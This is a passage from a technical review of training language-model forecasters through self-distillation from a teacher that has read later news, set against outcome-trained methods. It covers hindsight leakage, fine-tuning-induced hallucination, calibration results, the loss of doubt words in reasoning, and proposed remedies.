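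One pass over many unrelated questions should therefore teach mostly judgement. An experiment on ordinary fine-tuning supports this. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained models on 8,000 simple facts that the models could already reproduce and 8,000 that they couldn't. The models learned the format of the task in the first one or two passes and began to learn the new facts only after that.

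Memorization depends on how often the student trains on each fact, even if the questions differ. GPT-5 wrote 100 questions per disaster, so four passes could give the student up to 400 updates based on one article. *MixSD* cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning stored facts reliably only when the training data covered them broadly or repeated them in different words. A developer who writes ten questions about the same bill provides that kind of repetition, even in a single pass.

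The wording of a question also affects how far the student can use judgement. "Did the committee approve the bill on 12 May?" is a question of fact, and a student with only the April prompt can do little except guess or memorise the answer. It has more room for judgement with "Will parliament pass the bill by 30 June?"

Earlier documents also reduce the benefit of memorising. If the teacher reads the mid-April news, which takes its forecast to 80% or 54.3%, memorising each bill lowers the loss by only 0.033 more than good judgement does, instead of 0.453. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation in mathematics, similarly warns that a teacher with too much information can lead the student to memorise shortcuts that won't be available when the student is in use.

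A student may retain information from the hidden text even if it never repeats it. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied students whose teachers had seen reference answers. The answers a student wrote often revealed whether an example had been in its training data, but the probability it assigned to the reference answer revealed very little. When the teacher was a frozen copy of the original student, this leakage grew as training continued.

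### Facts that thousands of questions share

Using each question only once doesn't stop the student from learning the outcome of an event that affects thousands of questions. Suppose the opposition wins a general election in May, and the training set has thousands of questions dated 1 April about ministers, taxes, court appointments and exchange rates. The teacher's articles for these questions all reflect that win. The student can learn the result from some of the questions and use it to answer others.

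Models can make this kind of inference. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained models on scattered examples that depended on a hidden fact, such as the identity of a place called only "City 50337". It then tested whether they could use that fact elsewhere, for instance to name the city's typical foods. None of the training examples were in the prompt, so a model that answered correctly must have inferred the fact during training. Shenfeld and colleagues' student also succeeded on indirect questions, which shows that a model can use facts to answer questions other than those it was trained on. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models learn more from sources that other training data have confirmed, so thousands of consistent targets might make an election result especially easy to learn.

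Whether the student may use this knowledge depends on the forecast date. Suppose the question is whether parliament will repeal a property tax by December. The chance is 90% if the opposition wins and 10% if it loses. On 1 April the opposition has a 40% chance of winning, so the right forecast is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%. By June everyone knows that it won, and the right forecast is 90%. A student that has learned the result may use it in June, like any other background knowledge, but it is using hindsight if it answers 90% to the April question.

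This training discourages the student from ignoring the May result when a question is dated 1 April, because the targets for the April prompts already reflect that result. A developer should therefore treat the date of the latest document the teacher has read as the student's new knowledge cutoff, and trust only forecasts made after it.

Hindsight can also make the student appear to forecast well. If a developer tests it on more April questions of this kind, now that the opposition has won, a forecast of 90% has an expected Brier score of 0.09, better than the 0.32 for the 42% forecast it would make without hindsight. But if the student again treats a 40% chance of an opposition win as a certainty at the next election, it will answer 90% when the right forecast is 42%, and its expected score will be 0.47 instead of 0.24.

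Lawrence Phillips, of the forecasting company FutureSearch, co-wrote the post *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (nikos, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2024). In a discussion under it, he said that if a model were naively trained on later events, the updates would probably go partly into better judgement and partly into "knowing how the world played out" after the original cutoff. Another participant agreed, but thought that some improvement in general forecasting skill would still be important progress. This view is reasonable if the student will only forecast events after its new cutoff, and if learning some facts doesn't make it invent others.

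### Arguments that cite later events

The student is most likely to invent facts when it trains on the teacher's written arguments. Training on each sentence about the 12 May vote rewards the student for stating something it had no way of knowing, and it may learn to do the same for new bills, where it has no memorized vote to recall.

Shenfeld and colleagues saw a mild form of this. Their students sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when the prompt contained no text, because the teacher, which did have a text, often began that way. The researchers mostly eliminated these openings by ignoring the loss on the first few words of each response. They call this a heuristic and say a more principled solution remains an open problem.

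The fix would probably not be enough for a forecaster, because a reference to "reports from mid-May" can appear anywhere in an argument, and a false claim about a committee vote does more harm than an odd opening phrase. Training only on the probability avoids these problems, though the probability can still reflect a memorised outcome.

*SD-Search* warns that training can also push a student that searches for its own evidence to search less often instead of searching better. This happens when the teacher's prompt contains the answer, because the teacher then gives more probability to responses that skip the search. A forecaster could likewise learn to stop looking for news about the bill, even though it needs that news far more than its teacher did.

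### Whether imitation teaches a model to invent facts

The concern that imitation can teach a model to make things up is older than these methods. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about training chatbots, Schulman (2023) argued that imitating correct answers isn't enough to prevent hallucination, in which a model confidently states false claims. Goldberg (2023) set out the argument in writing in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

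When developers train a model to give the correct answer to a question, it learns to draw on its knowledge if it already knows the answer. If it doesn't, it may memorise that one answer, which does little harm, but it may also learn to answer questions in general whether or not it knows the answers. The developers can't easily avoid this, because they don't know what the model knows. Goldberg applies the same reasoning to distillation. A student that copies a model with different knowledge learns to make up answers when only the teacher knew the facts, and to decline some questions it could have answered.

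In the forecasting method, the student is deliberately not shown the later news that the teacher reads. It can still express its uncertainty by giving a probability such as 72.3%, but not by copying a sentence about a committee vote.

One reader of Goldberg's post objected that the problem arises only if training leaves the model's stored knowledge unchanged, and that a model learns the new fact when training updates all its weights, much as it learned facts in its original training. This objection doesn't help here, since a forecaster that has learned the result of the vote is recalling it instead of predicting it. Another reader pointed to results from OpenAI's InstructGPT, where models trained by imitation hallucinated less than models that had also had reinforcement learning.

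Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the concern by varying how many of the training examples contained facts new to the model. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) likewise found that models become overconfident in wrong answers as they acquire knowledge. Later training on new facts quickly damaged what the models had already learned.

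Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the main result and looked for its cause. Accuracy on familiar questions outside the training data peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. It didn't fall when all the training facts were already familiar.

If the cause were only a habit of always answering, the names in the new facts should not matter. To test this, the researchers taught models the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes. With a million new facts, realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while codes reduced it by at most 4 points. The researchers conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar names. Forecasting questions often involve similar names, such as this year's budget bill and last year's, so a student that memorises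 one bill's outcome might confuse it with the other's.

This doesn't refute Schulman's argument. Kaplan and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had previously answered the question correctly. They therefore measured forgetting, whereas a forecaster might invent news that it never knew. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two findings closer to that danger. When fine-tuned models face unfamiliar questions, they imitate the answers they learned for unfamiliar training questions. Newly learned answers also become more probable in contexts where they are irrelevant. On this evidence, a student trained on confident accounts of committee votes might well produce similar accounts for other bills, while one trained on moderate probabilities might learn to be cautious.

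Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. The first penalised the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself that had no extra text in its prompt. This cut the loss of familiar facts from 15 points to about 2. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, however, so the penalty would not stop a forecaster from memorising outcomes.

The second remedy was to update only the model's attention layers, which pass information between words, and freeze the feed-forward layers, where models store much of their factual knowledge. The model then learned only 1% of the new facts, compared with 95% in ordinary training, but still answered 95% of the familiar training questions correctly. This could train forecasters without making them store the later news. But the models in this experiment only had to learn to answer simple questions, and learning to weigh evidence may also require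 changing the frozen layers.

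## Experiments on what a better-informed teacher does to confidence

A teacher that has read the answer or the later news has good reason to be sure. A student trained to imitate it without reading either may learn to sound just as sure without learning any of the facts. Several studies from 2026 measured this on science, mathematics and search tasks, but not on forecasting questions.

### Confidence on science questions and tool calls

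Zhang and colleagues asked models to end each answer with a number between 0 and 1 stating their confidence in it. In one task the models answered multiple-choice chemistry questions, and in the other they chose a software tool for a user's request. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct with two existing kinds of on-policy distillation. In SDFT, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, the teacher's prompt contains a correct reference answer. In SDPO, the teacher's prompt contains one of the student's attempts that passed an automatic check.

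They measure overconfidence as the average confidence minus the accuracy. Each cell in the table gives the average confidence, then this gap in percentage points.

| Model and task | Before training | SDFT | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, science | 0.897 / +58.7 | 0.972 / +48.1 | 0.935 / +12.9 |
| Qwen, tool use | 0.971 / +32.4 | 0.996 / +32.0 | 0.973 / +31.1 |
| Olmo, science | 0.831 / +49.3 | 0.882 / +43.0 | 0.949 / +31.9 |
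| Olmo, tool use | 0.911 / +36.7 | 0.981 / +30.5 | 0.985 / +30.5 |

Distillation raised confidence in all eight cases, but it raised accuracy more, so the gap between the two shrank by 0.4 to 45.8 points. On tool use with Qwen, for example, SDFT raised confidence by 2.5 points and accuracy by 2.9. Zhang and colleagues write that distillation widened the gap, but this is inconsistent with their own figures. The models were badly overconfident before distillation and mostly remained so afterwards.

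Two other measures, expected calibration error and the Brier score, show the same pattern. Expected calibration error is computed by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. SDFT improved both measures for both models on both tasks. Distillation was also not clearly worse than training without a teacher. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, produced higher calibration error than SDPO in three of the four settings.

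The clearest harm was to the ranking of answers, measured by how often a right answer got strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. On tool use with Qwen, this rate fell from 0.396 to 0.085 after SDFT. Ties count as failures, so a model that wrote 1.0 after every answer would score zero. The fall therefore means the student gave nearly all its answers the same confidence, and a user could no longer tell which ones to check. SDFT also lowered the rate for Olmo on science, from 0.488 to 0.397, but raised it in the other two settings.

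Larger models did no better. When the researchers applied SDFT to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, average confidence ended up close to 1.0 at every size.

Part of the rise in confidence may come from the wording of the teacher's prompt. In the SDFT teacher prompt that the paper prints for tool use, the reference answer ends with "Confidence: 1.0". Including that number may have made the teacher more likely to output it, in addition to the effect of having the answer. Running SDFT again without that line would separate the two effects.

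### Three propositions about the teacher's certainty

Zhang and colleagues explain the overconfidence with three propositions. Let x be the question, z the extra text in the teacher's prompt, μ(x) the student's chance of answering correctly, and μ_T(x, z) the teacher's chance of answering correctly given both x and z.

The first is the averaging result for squared error. The student's best answer is the average of μ_T(x, z), which equals μ(x), and a student that gave this answer would be perfectly calibrated. The researchers argue that training doesn't reach this optimum, because the loss compares the student with one teacher answer at a time. As with the bills, this matters mainly when the student can recognise individual questions.

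The second proposition concerns entropy. If A is the model's written answer and I is mutual information, then

H(A | x, z) = H(A | x) − I(A; z | x),

so any informative text makes the teacher less uncertain on average. This alone doesn't make the student overconfident, since forward KL still teaches it the correct 72.3% for the bill. The proposition needs its second half, which is that reverse KL pulls the student toward the teacher's most certain answers, as it did when it raised the bill forecast to 92.8%.

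The third proposition is about selection. Developers choose the teacher's extra text because it is right, and this raises the teacher's average chance of success above the student's:

E[ μ_T(x, z) − μ(x) ] > 0.

Suppose a student solves half of the chemistry problems of a certain kind, while a teacher with the solutions solves 98%. The teacher can state 98% confidence on every problem and be well calibrated. The student then learns to state 98% under both forward and reverse KL, because the teacher never gives less confident answers that would lower the average.

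### Replacing the teacher's confidence with the student's success rate

Zhang and colleagues' remedy keeps the teacher's guidance on how to answer but discards its confidence. The student attempts each question several times, and an automatic checker marks the attempts. If six of eight are correct, the training program replaces the confidence figure in the student's answer, and any in the teacher's prompt, with 0.75. Distillation then proceeds as usual. The program recomputes the success rate during training, so the target rises as the student improves. Eight attempts per question were enough, but with fewer the student remained overconfident.

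On tool use with Qwen, the remedy cut the overconfidence gap after SDFT from +32.0 points to −0.7, and the ranking rate recovered from 0.085 to 0.555. But the calibration error was still 0.228. The gap can be near zero even when individual answers are miscalibrated, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel in the average.

A stricter test is whether the student's stated confidence earns a better Brier score than a constant would. A student that is right 70.6% of the time could write 0.706 after every answer and get a Brier score of 0.706 × 0.294 = 0.208. The last column of the table gives this constant-confidence score for each student trained with the remedy.

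| Model, task and method | Brier score without the remedy | With the remedy | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, science, SDFT | 0.477 | 0.281 | 0.250 |
| Qwen, tool use, SDFT | 0.320 | 0.242 | 0.208 |
| Olmo, science, SDFT | 0.423 | 0.260 | 0.247 |
| Olmo, tool use, SDFT | 0.303 | 0.186 | 0.201 |
| Qwen, science, SDPO | 0.177 | 0.134 | 0.158 |
| Qwen, tool use, SDPO | 0.303 | 0.164 | 0.206 |
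| Olmo, science, SDPO | 0.281 | 0.210 | 0.230 |
| Olmo, tool use, SDPO | 0.308 | 0.197 | 0.219 |

The remedy improved every score, and it beat the constant in every case with SDPO but in only one of four with SDFT. Its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.7. Two rival methods that used reinforcement learning to reward good calibration lost much more accuracy. On science with Qwen, they reached 65.8% and 61.6%, against 80.3% for SDPO with the remedy.

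Some of the remedy's benefit carried over to a new task. After SDFT on tool use alone, Qwen had a calibration error of 0.599 on the chemistry questions. With the remedy, the error was 0.358, which is still large.

The researchers also tried a version that needs no checker and instead counts how often the student's attempts agree with the informed teacher's answer. Its calibration error was 0.271 on science questions, compared with 0.266 with the checker, and 0.240 on tool use, compared with 0.228. This version matters for forecasting because no checker exists until the outcome is known.

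### When expressions of doubt disappear

A teacher's certainty can also change how the student reasons. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted uses of ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". The model they tested, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1, answered 100 hard mathematics problems with different amounts of help.

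| What the model read besides the problem | Average score | Length in tokens | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its long reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of the last kind. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Fine-tuning on 800 correct answers that the model had written without help lowered the score only to 51.0%. Both sets contained only correct answers, so the damage came from how the model had written them. Someone who can already see the solution doesn't need to try an approach, doubt it and go back.

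On-policy distillation from a frozen teacher with the full solution did similar harm, cutting the AIME 2024 score by about 40%. Removing the long reasoning from the teacher's solution reduced the damage. A teacher whose weights slowly followed the student's made the damage worse.

The answers written with the solution in view were also much shorter, so the loss of doubt words might not have caused the drop in scores. To check, the researchers ran ordinary reinforcement learning with no informed teacher and penalised the ten words directly. Answers again became shorter and scores fell, though by less than under distillation. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a related test, in which two models trained on 800 of their own correct answers with the doubt removed. Their AIME 2024 scores fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and from 16.7%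 to 3.3%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the competition has only thirty questions and the drops amount to two and four of them. Robert and Qader note that changing only the random seed can move such a score by up to fifteen points.

Shorter and more confident reasoning isn't always worse. On chemistry questions, SDPO shortened answers and improved accuracy. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between chemistry and mathematics to the variety of problems. The chemistry questions came in six main types, which appeared in both training and testing, whereas the mathematics set had 14,000 distinct problems and the test problems were of other kinds. When the researchers varied the number of training problems from 1 to 512, distillation worked well on the training problems when there were 128 or fewer. It harmed performance on problems outside the training set, and the harm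 was greatest with the smallest training sets.

Forecasting questions are probably closer to the mathematics problems, because next year's questions will concern events unlike this year's. In a forecast, an expression of doubt such as "The committee might delay the hearing" helps the model reach an answer and also names an outcome that the probability has to cover. A teacher that has read that the committee approved the bill is unlikely to write that sentence, and a student that copies its style may leave delays out of its reasoning.

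### How much the teacher's extra text contributes

Some other studies suggest that the extra text matters less than the method's logic implies. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 mathematics problems. The student always answered directly, although Qwen3 models can also reason at length first. The table gives the student's average score on four mathematics tests.

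| Teacher | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 35.6 |
| Answers directly, has the correct solution | 59.5 |
| Answers directly, has the solution to a different problem | 67.6 |
| Reasons at length, has the correct solution | 59.4 |
| Reasons at length, has no solution | 60.3 |

Students did better when the teacher had the solution to a different problem than when it had the correct solution. The researchers trained each student only once, so small differences may be chance, but this advantage was statistically significant on two of the four tests and also appeared in smaller models. On science questions, it made little difference which solution the teacher had. A student can therefore improve even when its teacher lacks the correct solution. During training, the students' predictions moved more toward those the original model makes when it reasons at length than in the direction the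 solution indicated, but Shrestha and Tessier caution that this doesn't show what caused the improvement.

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found that giving the teacher extra text contributed little. For each of 5,319 problems, they wrote six versions of the text, all with the same final answer, ranging from the bare answer to a complete reasoning trace. A teacher with no extra text raised the score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 1.8 points, and a teacher with the wrong answer raised it by 1.7. The best version, a polished solution, raised it by 3.1, but its advantage over no text was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing six versions. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the complete trace added 2.0 points halfway through training.

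Their results also show that suppressing doubt words can't be the whole cause of the damage to reasoning, though it may contribute. Every version of the text made the teacher less likely than the student to use words such as "wait" and "check". This happened both when the student wrote short direct answers in training, which improved its later reasoning, and when it wrote long reasoned ones, which made its reasoning worse. Weakening the loss on those words barely changed how often the student used them.

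Given these findings, any improvement in a forecasting student should be interpreted cautiously. Training on the May news might raise its score only by drawing out a habit of careful reasoning, and articles about a different bill might work equally well. The control with mismatched articles would show whether this is the case, and it should compare calibration as well as accuracy. If the teacher with the wrong articles produces an equally overconfident student, the overconfidence comes from the form of the prompt.

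A larger difference between teacher and student doesn't reliably produce a better student. Tian and colleagues measured how much each kind of text changed the teacher's predictions before training. The full solution changed them most at all three model sizes, but it produced the best student only at the smallest size. By analogy, a developer shouldn't prefer late articles just because they change the teacher's forecast the most.

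### Keeping retrieved documents from the teacher

*SD-Search*, which trains models that search for evidence, hides the retrieved documents from the teacher because they would leak the answer. For each question, the student makes five attempts, each with its own searches. The teacher's prompt lists the search terms from all five and labels each attempt correct or incorrect, but omits the documents and the student's reasoning.

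A 3-billion-parameter model answered 42.8% of questions correctly on average across seven tests when the teacher's prompt left out the documents and reasoning. Accuracy fell by 3.0 points when the prompt kept them, and by 3.4 points when the teacher saw only the documents from the current search. The researchers also applied the distillation loss only to the student's search terms. Extending it to the reasoning and answers lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, and they suspect that the teacher's overconfident targets discouraged the student from exploring.

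A forecasting teacher has to read later documents because its advantage comes from them. But the study suggests treating the search and the forecast separately. A developer could use one teacher, shown which searches led to good forecasts, to train the student's choice of search terms, and another, shown the later news, to train its probability estimates.

*Self-Retrospection Distillation* comes closer to forecasting, because its student predicts what might go wrong before attempting a task. The student learns to make these predictions from the probabilities of a teacher that has seen the finished attempt and the correct answer. With a 4-billion-parameter model, adding this training to reinforcement learning raised average scores from 46.2% to 56.3% in mathematics and from 48.3% to 56.3% in search tasks.

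However, these success rates don't show whether the predictions were accurate. The main experiments also trained only on failed attempts, the reverse of the selection in the third proposition. A student trained this way learns what tends to go wrong when an attempt fails, but not how often attempts fail, and a forecaster needs to know both.

### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

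Forecasting differs from these tasks first in the source of its uncertainty. A chemistry question already has an answer, and a model that is unsure of it can become surer by getting better at chemistry. SDPO cut Qwen's overconfidence on science from 58.7 to 12.9 points by raising its accuracy from 31.0% to 80.6%, while its confidence rose only slightly. No amount of skill can remove the uncertainty about the bill. If 72.3% of similar bills pass and the April evidence can't distinguish them further, a student that always answers "pass" is right 72.3% of the time, and any confidence above that is excessive.

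The second difference is what the number refers to. Suppose the teacher answers "pass" or "fail" and states its confidence in that answer. After favourable news it answers "pass" with 99% confidence, and after unfavourable news it answers "fail" with 90% confidence. Both figures are correct, and they average 96.3%. A student that learns this average will state 96.3% confidence in an answer that is right 72.3% of the time, making it 24 points overconfident even with forward KL and news that nobody selected.

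The error arises because the teacher and the student each judge their own answers, and the teacher's answers are better. If both state the probability that the bill will pass, they are judging the same event, and the average is the correct 72.3%. A developer should therefore always ask for the probability of the event. Much of the overconfidence that Zhang and colleagues describe would then not arise in the forecaster.

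The selection problem also changes. Chemistry solutions are in the teacher's prompt because they are correct, while a developer can collect May articles without knowing how the vote went. Even selecting for correctness does less harm here. Take 1,000 bills and keep only those where the May news pointed to the actual result. This leaves 693 bills that passed after favourable news and 270 that failed after unfavourable news. The teacher's average forecast for them is

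(693 × 0.99 + 270 × 0.10) / 963 = 74.0%,

only slightly above 72.3%, because the selection removes misleading news in both directions. Selecting in one direction is much worse, as happens when newspapers cover events but not their absence.

But other causes of overconfidence remain. Reverse KL still teaches the student to forecast 92.8%, however the question is worded, and a student that copies written arguments can still stop considering alternatives. Comparing the average forecast with the pass rate can also miss overconfidence. A student trained on written forecasts might answer 99% seven times in ten and 10% the other three, regardless of whether the bill will pass. Its average forecast is 72.3%, which equals the pass rate. But if each forecast is treated as a yes-or-no answer, so that 10% becomes a "no" with 90% confidence, the average confidence is 96.3% and the accuracy is 0.7 × 0.723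 + 0.3 × 0.277 = 58.9%. The gap is 37 points, larger than Qwen's on tool use.

### An equivalent remedy for forecasts

The remedy doesn't carry over directly. Suppose the student answers "pass" in 70% of its attempts. Its success rate is 70% for each bill that passes and 30% for each that fails, which averages 58.9% over all the bills. This average is a fair estimate of how reliable the student's answers are, but it isn't the probability that a bill will pass. If the student always answers "pass", its success rate is 100% or 0% for each bill, and the remedy becomes the same as training on outcomes.

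The version without a checker has a similar limit. A student that always answers "pass" agrees with the informed teacher on 70% of the bills, which is close to the right probability. If it answers "pass" only 70% of the time, agreement falls to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.

A model can attempt a chemistry question eight times, but there is only one real version of the May news. Asking the model to imagine other versions would not help much, because how often each outcome appeared would depend on the model's own expectations, which the training is partly meant to correct. The repeated cases therefore have to come from other questions.

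One option is to group bills that looked alike on 1 April and replace each target with the teacher's average forecast for the group. With eight bills, six with favourable news and two with unfavourable news, the target would be 76.8%. Such small groups are too noisy, because the standard error is about 14 points, and reducing it to 5 would take 67 bills. If the average for each bill leaves out that bill's own later news, the target contains almost no information about that bill's outcome, so the student has little to memorise. An event that affected the whole group, such as a change of government, would still affect the targets.

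The other option is to group questions by the student's own forecast. For all the questions on which the student wrote about 99%, the developer averages the teacher's forecasts and replaces the 99% with that average. The student that wrote 99% or 10% at random would learn to write 72.3% each time, because the teacher's forecasts average 72.3% in both groups. Its expected Brier score would improve from 0.367 to 0.200. These groups can contain hundreds of questions, which removes most of the noise. But a group may mix bills that pass more often than its average with elections that turn out "yes" less often, so the developer should split it by subject where there are enough questions.

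In either case, the developer should overwrite only the number. Zhang and colleagues keep the teacher's influence on the rest of the answer, which makes sense when the teacher demonstrates a valid solution. But a forecasting teacher would reintroduce the committee vote into the argument, so the student should write its argument from the April evidence, and the training loss should exclude those words.

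Overwriting the target is unnecessary when training with forward KL on the probability of "yes", because this training already averages over similar questions and can find finer groups than a developer would define. It is useful mainly for models that write their forecasts as text, where the usual loss can't produce the average.

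## Language-model forecasters trained on real outcomes

Most developers who train forecasters use the actual outcome as the target. In the bill example, the student sees only the April prompt, but the developer waits for the deadline and scores the forecast against what parliament did. The target is 1 or 0, whereas a teacher that had read the May news would have given 99% or 10%. Several teams have trained models this way on real news questions and tested them on later events, so their results are a natural comparison for distillation.

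The main studies use versions of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, each ending in a probability. The training program scores them, subtracts the group's average score, and makes the above-average answers more likely. Suppose four answers put the bill's chance of passing at 40%, 55%, 70% and 85%. If the bill passes, the 85% answer gets the best log score, and if it fails, the 40% answer does. Across many such bills, 72.3% of which pass, the 70% answer has the best average score, at −0.59, compared with −0.64 for 85% and −0.65 for 55%.

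### Questions generated from dated news

For *Future-as-Label*, the researchers froze a news archive at a cutoff date and generated yes-or-no questions about later events. A separate frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read later news and recorded what had happened. Like the teacher in the distillation method, Gemini had access to later news, but it reported settled outcomes instead of probabilities. The researchers discarded questions that Gemini couldn't resolve with high confidence.

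They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025, using the log score as the reward. Both test sets start in February 2025. One contains 500 questions generated in the same way as the training questions, and the other contains 293 written by people for Metaculus. Each cell gives the Brier score, then the expected calibration error; lower is better for both.

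| Forecaster | Metaculus questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 / 0.218 | 0.243 / 0.173 |
| The same, median of seven answers | 0.239 / 0.229 | 0.248 / 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 / 0.191 | 0.226 / 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on outcomes | 0.179 / 0.104 | 0.198 / 0.060 |

The trained model beat one seven times its size. Taking the median of seven answers helped little, so the gain didn't come from averaging out random variation. Qwen3's knowledge cutoff is unclear, so the model may already have seen news about the earliest test events. But before training, its scores were barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, so it can't have recalled many outcomes.

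*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* repeats the procedure with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, and compares five scoring rules as rewards on 965 test questions. All five lowered both calibration error and Brier score. Training with the log score reduced calibration error most, from 0.110 to 0.043, while training with the Brier score reduced the Brier score most, from 0.186 to 0.165. A rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50% reduced calibration error only to 0.095, although it also rewards honest forecasts.

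The model's ability to rank the questions improved much less, with AUC rising from 0.725 to 0.751 at best. Much of the gain therefore came from putting the probabilities at the right level. Training moved many forecasts downward, which suited a test set where only 28.5% of the questions resolved to yes.

### Open-ended questions and the choice of reward

Chandak and colleagues trained their model, OpenForecaster, mainly on questions with short written answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model outputs one answer and a probability q that the answer is correct.

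Such questions can easily give away the answer when they are written from news articles. More than 40% of the questions Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the answer, so they had a second model rewrite or reject them. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the forecaster worse, probably because it learned to rely on leaked answers. After they removed the leaks, training helped, and 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than 30,000 with only the leaks removed. *Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version of the paper, focuses on this curation. A student model could learn the same habit if its prompt for an April forecast accidentally included news from May.

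The forecaster's prompt also included up to five news excerpts, all published at least a month before the question resolved. Even with this gap, retrieval improved accuracy by 9% to 18% across models.

The researchers compared three rewards. Under their version of the Brier score, a correct answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

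2pq − q²,

which is highest at q = p, where it equals p². A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns only 0.01 on average, so the model has little reason to look for one. Trained on this reward alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.

When the reward was accuracy alone, the stated probability q didn't affect it, and the model became so badly calibrated that its Brier-type score fell below zero, the score for stating 0% every time. Adding the accuracy reward to the Brier-type score worked best. The same 10% guess then earns 0.11 on average, and the model still does best by stating q honestly because the added point for a correct answer doesn't depend on q. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The researchers used the Brier score alone for yes-or-no questions, which don't need the accuracy bonus because the model doesn't have to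 come up with a name.

The final test had 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from five news outlets that had supplied no training questions. The trained 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B and was more accurate than Qwen3-235B. Performance fell gradually from month to month, but the trained model outperformed its untrained version throughout.

Calibration also improved on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and on two sets of academic questions, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Memorized news outcomes would help little with these, so the model must have learned something more general about how confident to be.

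The evidence on consistency is weaker. The main text reports that contradictions among long-range forecasts fell by 44% on one measure and 19% on another, but the figures in the detailed results are 15% and 4%. In those results, a check closely related to the martingale property improved by 18% and 19%, but contradictions between the forecasts for an event and its opposite grew by 46% and 37%.

### Several forecast dates for the same event

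*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a training environment from 1,568 resolved events on the prediction market Polymarket and 18.8 million dated news articles. A model forecasts each event on several dates and can search only the articles available by each date. The training events all closed before March 2026, and the test events all opened in March or later.

The environment also shows how much news improves a model's later forecasts. Averaged over 12 models, the Brier score was 0.670 for forecasts made early in an event and 0.606 for those made near its end. This version of the score adds the squared errors for every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2. The market's score improved from 0.597 to 0.438. The models therefore improved about 40% as much as the market, though traders may have had information that wasn't in the archive. If the models were calibrated, an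 improvement of 0.064 would mean that their probabilities on a yes-or-no question moved by an average squared amount of about 0.03. That is much closer to the figure for the bill teacher with mid-April documents (0.014) than with May documents (0.166).

The researchers also fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on the research and forecasts of a larger one. The larger model saw no later news, so this was ordinary distillation. The student's Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749, but most of that gain only brought it level with giving every answer the same probability, which would have scored 0.771.

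*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same environment to train GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, on outcomes. The model forecast each event from several dates, and these forecasts were scored against the same outcome, so 1,028 events provided 3,965 training tasks. The table compares Brier scores on Forecast-Dojo's test events and on another benchmark, FutureX.

| Training | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
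|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| OpenForecaster's method | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |

Using several dates helped most when the event was still far off, improving the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the close and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. On Forecast-Dojo, the model trained with OpenForecaster's method did worse than the untrained model. The researchers suspect that training on ready-made excerpts taught the model too little about searching, because it used its tools less often after training.

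When both models had the same articles, AlphaBet's trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. It still scored 0.035 better when neither had articles, so more than half of its advantage did not depend on reading news. Training had probably corrected general errors, such as overconfidence. A student trained on later forecasts might improve for the same reason, so an experiment should also test it without articles.

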